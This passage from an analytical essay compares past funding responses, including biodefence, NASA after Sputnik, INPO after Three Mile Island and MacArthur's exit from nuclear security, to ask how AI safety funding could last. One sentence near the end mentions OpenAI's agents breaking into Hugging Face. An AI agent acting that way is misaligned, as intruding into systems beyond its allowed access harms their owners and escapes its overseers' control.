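Charities working to prevent nuclear war and the theft of nuclear material show what can happen without such a payer. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, gave this field more than $100 million between 2014 and 2020, and in some years supplied over half of the field's philanthropic funding. In 2021, it announced that it would make a last round of grants and then leave. An evaluation it had commissioned had cast doubt on whether its programme could reach its main goal.

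By rough estimates, philanthropic funding for the field fell from $50 million a year to $30 million. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and made repeated nuclear threats, but MacArthur didn't reverse its decision and other donors didn't replace its funding.

MacArthur had funded the subject since the 1980s, so this case illustrates the risk of depending on one major funder more than the effect of a shock. AI safety has a similar weakness because it relies heavily on Coefficient Giving.

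### Which features went with lasting money

| Case | Who paid | Set in law? | Permanent body? | Did industry have its own reason to pay? | Did reminders recur? | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biodefence after 2001 | Taxpayers | Programmes yes, yearly sums no | Yes | Little, though drug companies gained from contracts | Yes | Twelvefold rise that lasted, eroded by inflation |
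| US emergency money for COVID-19 | Taxpayers | Yes, as one-off sums | Few new ones | Little, apart from makers of vaccines and drugs | Yes | Mostly a pulse |
| Space after Sputnik | Taxpayers | NASA yes, yearly sums no | Yes, NASA | No, contractors wanted to be paid | Until the mid-1960s | Rose for years, then fell, but stayed far above its old level |
| Reactor safety after Three Mile Island | Reactor owners | No | Yes, INPO | Yes, a strong one | Yes | Still paid after 47 years |
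| Nuclear security charity | A few foundations | No | No shared funding body | No | Yes | Fell by roughly two-fifths after one donor left |

Having a permanent body is the factor most consistently associated with lasting funding. Biodefence, space and reactor safety all had one, and all kept a large part of the funding they gained. NASA's later cuts and the shrinking hospital grants show that a body can survive on much less than its peak budget. Expectations of lasting funding may also lead to permanent bodies, because politicians are more likely to create one for a problem they already expect to keep funding.

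Funding has been steadiest where industry had its own reason to pay, but that reason was strong only in INPO's case. The recent growth in spending on vaccines and stockpiles gives this pattern some support, although the companies involved benefit from that money rather than provide it.

Legal backing does not guarantee lasting funding. A law can establish a programme and still leave Congress to decide its budget every year. Congress can also cut amounts already fixed in law. In 2010, it set up the Prevention and Public Health Fund with yearly amounts written into the law, but it has since removed almost $13 billion of the $33 billion planned for 2013 to 2029. An organisation can also last without a law requiring it, as INPO did.

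Reminders of a danger did less to raise lasting funding than one might expect. Flu, Ebola and COVID-19 each brought billions of dollars in emergency money but barely changed the CDC's regular budget. Russian nuclear threats didn't bring the MacArthur Foundation back to nuclear funding. Reminders may still have strengthened INPO, whose members already had a reason to fund it and could act through it.

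Relying on a few donors seems to be the riskiest way to fund a field. Taxpayers were a steadier source, but they were more willing to pay for emergencies than for routine work. That matters for AI safety because most of its work is routine, such as training researchers and testing each new model.

### Limits of the comparison

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of five features, particularly when several of the features occur together. The cases also differ greatly in size, and lasting funding doesn't prove that the work did any good.

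A more serious problem is that all these cases are famous, some because of what followed. People study INPO because it worked. The chemical industry adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that American companies in the programme were reducing their pollution no faster than those outside it. Accidents that led to no new body rarely appear in lists of precedents, so such lists make lasting responses look more common than they are.

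The precedents also differ from capability shocks in how they affected investors. Apart from Sputnik, the shocks were harms or threats, and Three Mile Island was a disaster for companies that owned reactors. A jump in AI capability is usually good news for AI investors.

Even an AI incident may not give AI companies the motive that reactor owners had. OpenAI's customers kept buying after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its rivals' customers had no obvious reason to leave either. A law making all the leading AI companies share the cost of a serious accident at any one of them would put them in a position closer to that of the reactor owners who founded INPO.
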